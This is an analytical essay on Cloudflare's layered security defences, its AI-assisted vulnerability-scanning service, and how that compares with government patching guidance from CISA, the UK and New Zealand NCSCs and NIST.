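The June post on defence describes the layers that Cloudflare uses itself. It explains what each one is for but says little about how each could fail, so the last column here is mostly inference from how they work:

| Layer | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall rules | Requests that match known attacks | Unknown attacks, and known ones in a new form |
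| Attack score | New requests that resemble past attacks | Attacks that look like normal use |
| API Shield | Requests that don't fit the expected format | Harmful requests that do fit it |
| Bot Management | Automated probing | Slow or convincingly human visitors |
| Zero Trust Network Access | People opening internal tools without permission | Intruders using the identity of someone with permission |
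| Shared sign-in | Company accounts with weak or inconsistent login rules | An attacker who controls the sign-in system |
| AI Gateway and MCP Server Portal | Unrecorded use of AI tools and agents | Harmful actions by an approved agent |

The first two layers, rules and a score, belong to the web application firewall. Rules describe particular attacks, while the score comes from a machine-learning model trained by Cloudflare on past attack traffic. The model rates every request from 1 to 99, with low numbers for requests that look like attacks. Cloudflare argues that a new exploit is nearly always a rearrangement of old ones, so the model can catch attacks that nobody has written a rule for. This is plausible for malicious database commands, which tend to look alike, but less so for attacks that exploit a flaw in a program's logic. For example, if an online shop shows any invoice to anyone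 who types in its number, a request for a stranger's invoice looks just like a request for one's own. Cloudflare's September test also showed that an attacker who adapts can find gaps in the firewall.

API Shield instead describes valid requests and refuses everything else. (An API is the part of a service that other programs send requests to.) If the description limits names to 50 characters, the overflow in the example can't happen, whatever an attacker writes in the field. But some attacks fit the description, such as the request for a stranger's invoice. Cloudflare therefore goes too far when it says API Shield neutralises the advantage of frontier models because even thousands of variations of an attack won't fit. The description can also be too loose, especially if Cloudflare derived it from past traffic that contained odd requests.

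Bot Management estimates how likely it is that a program sent a request and is supposed to stop models from mapping a site before they attack it. It does nothing about attackers who study an open-source library on their own machines and send a single request once the exploit works.

The remaining layers limit what an intruder or a careless employee can reach inside the company. Under *zero trust*, the system checks identity and permission on every request, so being on the company's network is not enough to gain access. In one case, a Cloudflare engineer released an internal tool with the wrong settings, which on an ordinary network would have exposed everything on the same segment. Because of these checks, only the tool was exposed. Cloudflare then built a feature that keeps new tools unreachable until someone sets an access policy for them. This is a single case and involved no attacker,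 but it is the post's most concrete evidence that containment works.

Cloudflare's safeguards for AI agents rely mostly on records. Its agents connect to company systems through one portal, which uses a common standard called MCP and logs each action. Cloudflare also says that seeing what its engineers were building with AI has been more useful than blocking it. Logs help an investigator afterwards, but they don't stop an agent from doing damage.

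None of these layers fully protects the software that runs them. A firewall has to read a request before it can block it, so an attack that exploits an overflow in the code that reads requests may succeed first. Mythos Preview scanned this kind of code in Cloudflare's edge data path and protocol stack, but Cloudflare did not discuss the problem in its June post. To protect such code, Cloudflare presumably relies much more on patches, memory-safe languages and isolating programs from one another, though the post includes little about isolation.

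Cloudflare tests its layers of defence with a *red team*, employees who attack their own company to find weaknesses. In tests inside the company, the team assumes that the outer defences have already failed and checks how far it could get with one stolen identity. It repeats the attack after each change to the defences. This is a sensible way to test containment, but Cloudflare published no results, such as how often the team still reached something sensitive.

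### Cloudflare's commercial interest

Cloudflare says the arrangement in the table is "built almost entirely from Cloudflare's own products" and that customers can buy each layer. It adds that the principles also apply to other companies' products.

Cloudflare warns against relying on faster patches, and it sells defences that limit damage. That doesn't make the warning wrong, but it is the opinion of an experienced company rather than a result of the Mythos Preview test. Cloudflare used the model to find bugs in code. It didn't compare the harm those bugs would have done with and without such defences, or measure whether a dollar spent on firewalls prevents more damage than a dollar spent on faster testing. The test supports the warning only by showing that there are many bugs to defend against. Anthropic has a similar interest in faster patches, because it sells models that write them.

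The service that Cloudflare announced in September scans code using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Cyber. For each vulnerability, it proposes a patch and, where the evidence allows, a firewall rule to reduce the danger while engineers review the patch. Sanderson and colleagues explain that each rule covers only the kind of request that can reach the faulty code. If Cloudflare can't tie a flaw to a specific address on the site, it proposes no rule. It tests rules on invented requests instead of the customer's traffic. This avoids disturbing real visitors but may not reveal that a rule blocks unusual, legitimate requests.

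The model can't apply a patch or a rule. The customer decides what to implement and can authorise Cloudflare to deploy the rules. Customers have to let Cloudflare read their source code, and parts of it go to OpenAI's servers after Cloudflare removes what the investigation doesn't need.

SiliconANGLE reported that the service was open only to selected enterprise customers, starting with one application each, and that Cloudflare had not disclosed a price. Cloudflare justified the service partly by the growing number of known flaws. The US National Vulnerability Database had added 60,475 by September, already 26% more than in all of 2025. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said the company was leaving behind the practice of chasing patches "one vulnerability at a time". That description fits the service poorly, since it proposes a patch for every vulnerability it finds. The design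 is sensible, though, because the rule gives customers time to apply the patch that removes the flaw.

### Advice for those who buy nothing from Cloudflare

Government agencies that have no such products to sell support much of Cloudflare's argument, but they put more weight on patching. Souppaya and Scarfone write that only a patch, update or upgrade can completely remove a flaw without also removing some of the software's functions. Firewalls and separated networks reduce the risk while the flaw remains. Unlike Cloudflare, Souppaya and Scarfone conclude from zero trust that patching each system is more important, because most systems no longer sit behind a protective perimeter.

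CISA's rules for US federal agencies are an official version of the speed limit. On 10 June, the day after Cloudflare's post on its layers, the agency gave civilian departments three calendar days to deal with the most dangerous flaws. They can fix the software, disable it or take it off the internet, according to Satter (2026), in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*. The last two options need no patch or new product, but the department loses the use of the system.

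The law firm Wiley, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, calls the three-day deadline "extremely aggressive", although it is 36 times as long as two hours. Wiley also notes that the deadline assumes a patch or another remedy already exists.

The three-day deadline is workable because it covers few flaws. CISA (2026) ranks flaws by how exposed the system is, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much damage they could do afterwards. At one large agency that CISA analysed, 1% of the flaws fell under the deadline and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade, according to Paubox. Cloudflare uses the same approach when it sorts its own findings by actual exposure. Any organisation can do the same if it knows which systems it runs and which of them face the internet.

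According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, agencies should spend the first two hours assessing a newly listed flaw rather than patching it. They decide whether it needs the fastest treatment and a later check for intruders. If it does, they call in a response team and work out which systems a possible break-in could involve. Over the rest of the first day, they should save evidence that would vanish when a computer loses power. A team hurrying to install a patch within two hours could easily neglect to save it. A patch keeps new attackers out but doesn't remove one already inside, and the restart that often follows can erase that evidence.

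Britain's NCSC advises organisations to install updates by default, preferably automatically. The Stack's *NCSC vuln management guide details why to update by default* gives the NCSC's recommended times from early 2024 as five days for services that face the internet and a week for operating systems and applications. Qualys adds that internal systems and those with no outside connection can take up to 14 days. The NCSC also wants organisations to test updates without delaying them. A canary deployment does both, because the first few machines to get the update serve as the test. This answers Cloudflare's objection better than a two-hour limit or a full day of tests before any installation.

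On 1 May 2026, the NCSC warned organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a surge of urgent updates as AI uncovers old flaws, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. It reissued its guidance the same day, and SQ Magazine reports that updating by default is still one of the guidance's five principles. Organisations that can't install every update at once should start with internet-facing devices and work inwards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*.

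The agencies also agree with Cloudflare that patches are not enough. "We can't patch everything," the NCSC's Chichester said in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead"*, adding that the design of systems would become an important part of defence. New Zealand's cyber agency calls effective security controls the best line of defence as AI finds more flaws (NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026)). The need for other defences is clearest for old machines whose makers no longer issue updates. An organisation that can't replace such a machine can at least cut it off from the internet and the rest of its network. NIST has published a practical guide that covers isolation as an alternative to patching.

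Much of Cloudflare's advice therefore applies to organisations that buy nothing from it. An organisation can switch off features it doesn't use, require a second proof of identity, give each employee access only to the tools they need, and keep important systems on separate networks. These steps take staff time but don't depend on any one supplier.

Other parts of the advice don't apply to small companies. They don't see a fifth of the web, get no early word of flaws like React2Shell, and have nobody to write a firewall rule within 12 hours. They also have fewer layers of defence in front of their software, so they depend more on quick patches than Cloudflare does. Automatic updates are probably their best protection, even if one occasionally breaks something.

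Regular updates also make emergencies easier to handle. Souppaya and Scarfone warn that an urgent patch may depend on earlier ones, so an organisation that has put off routine updates for months may have to install them all first.
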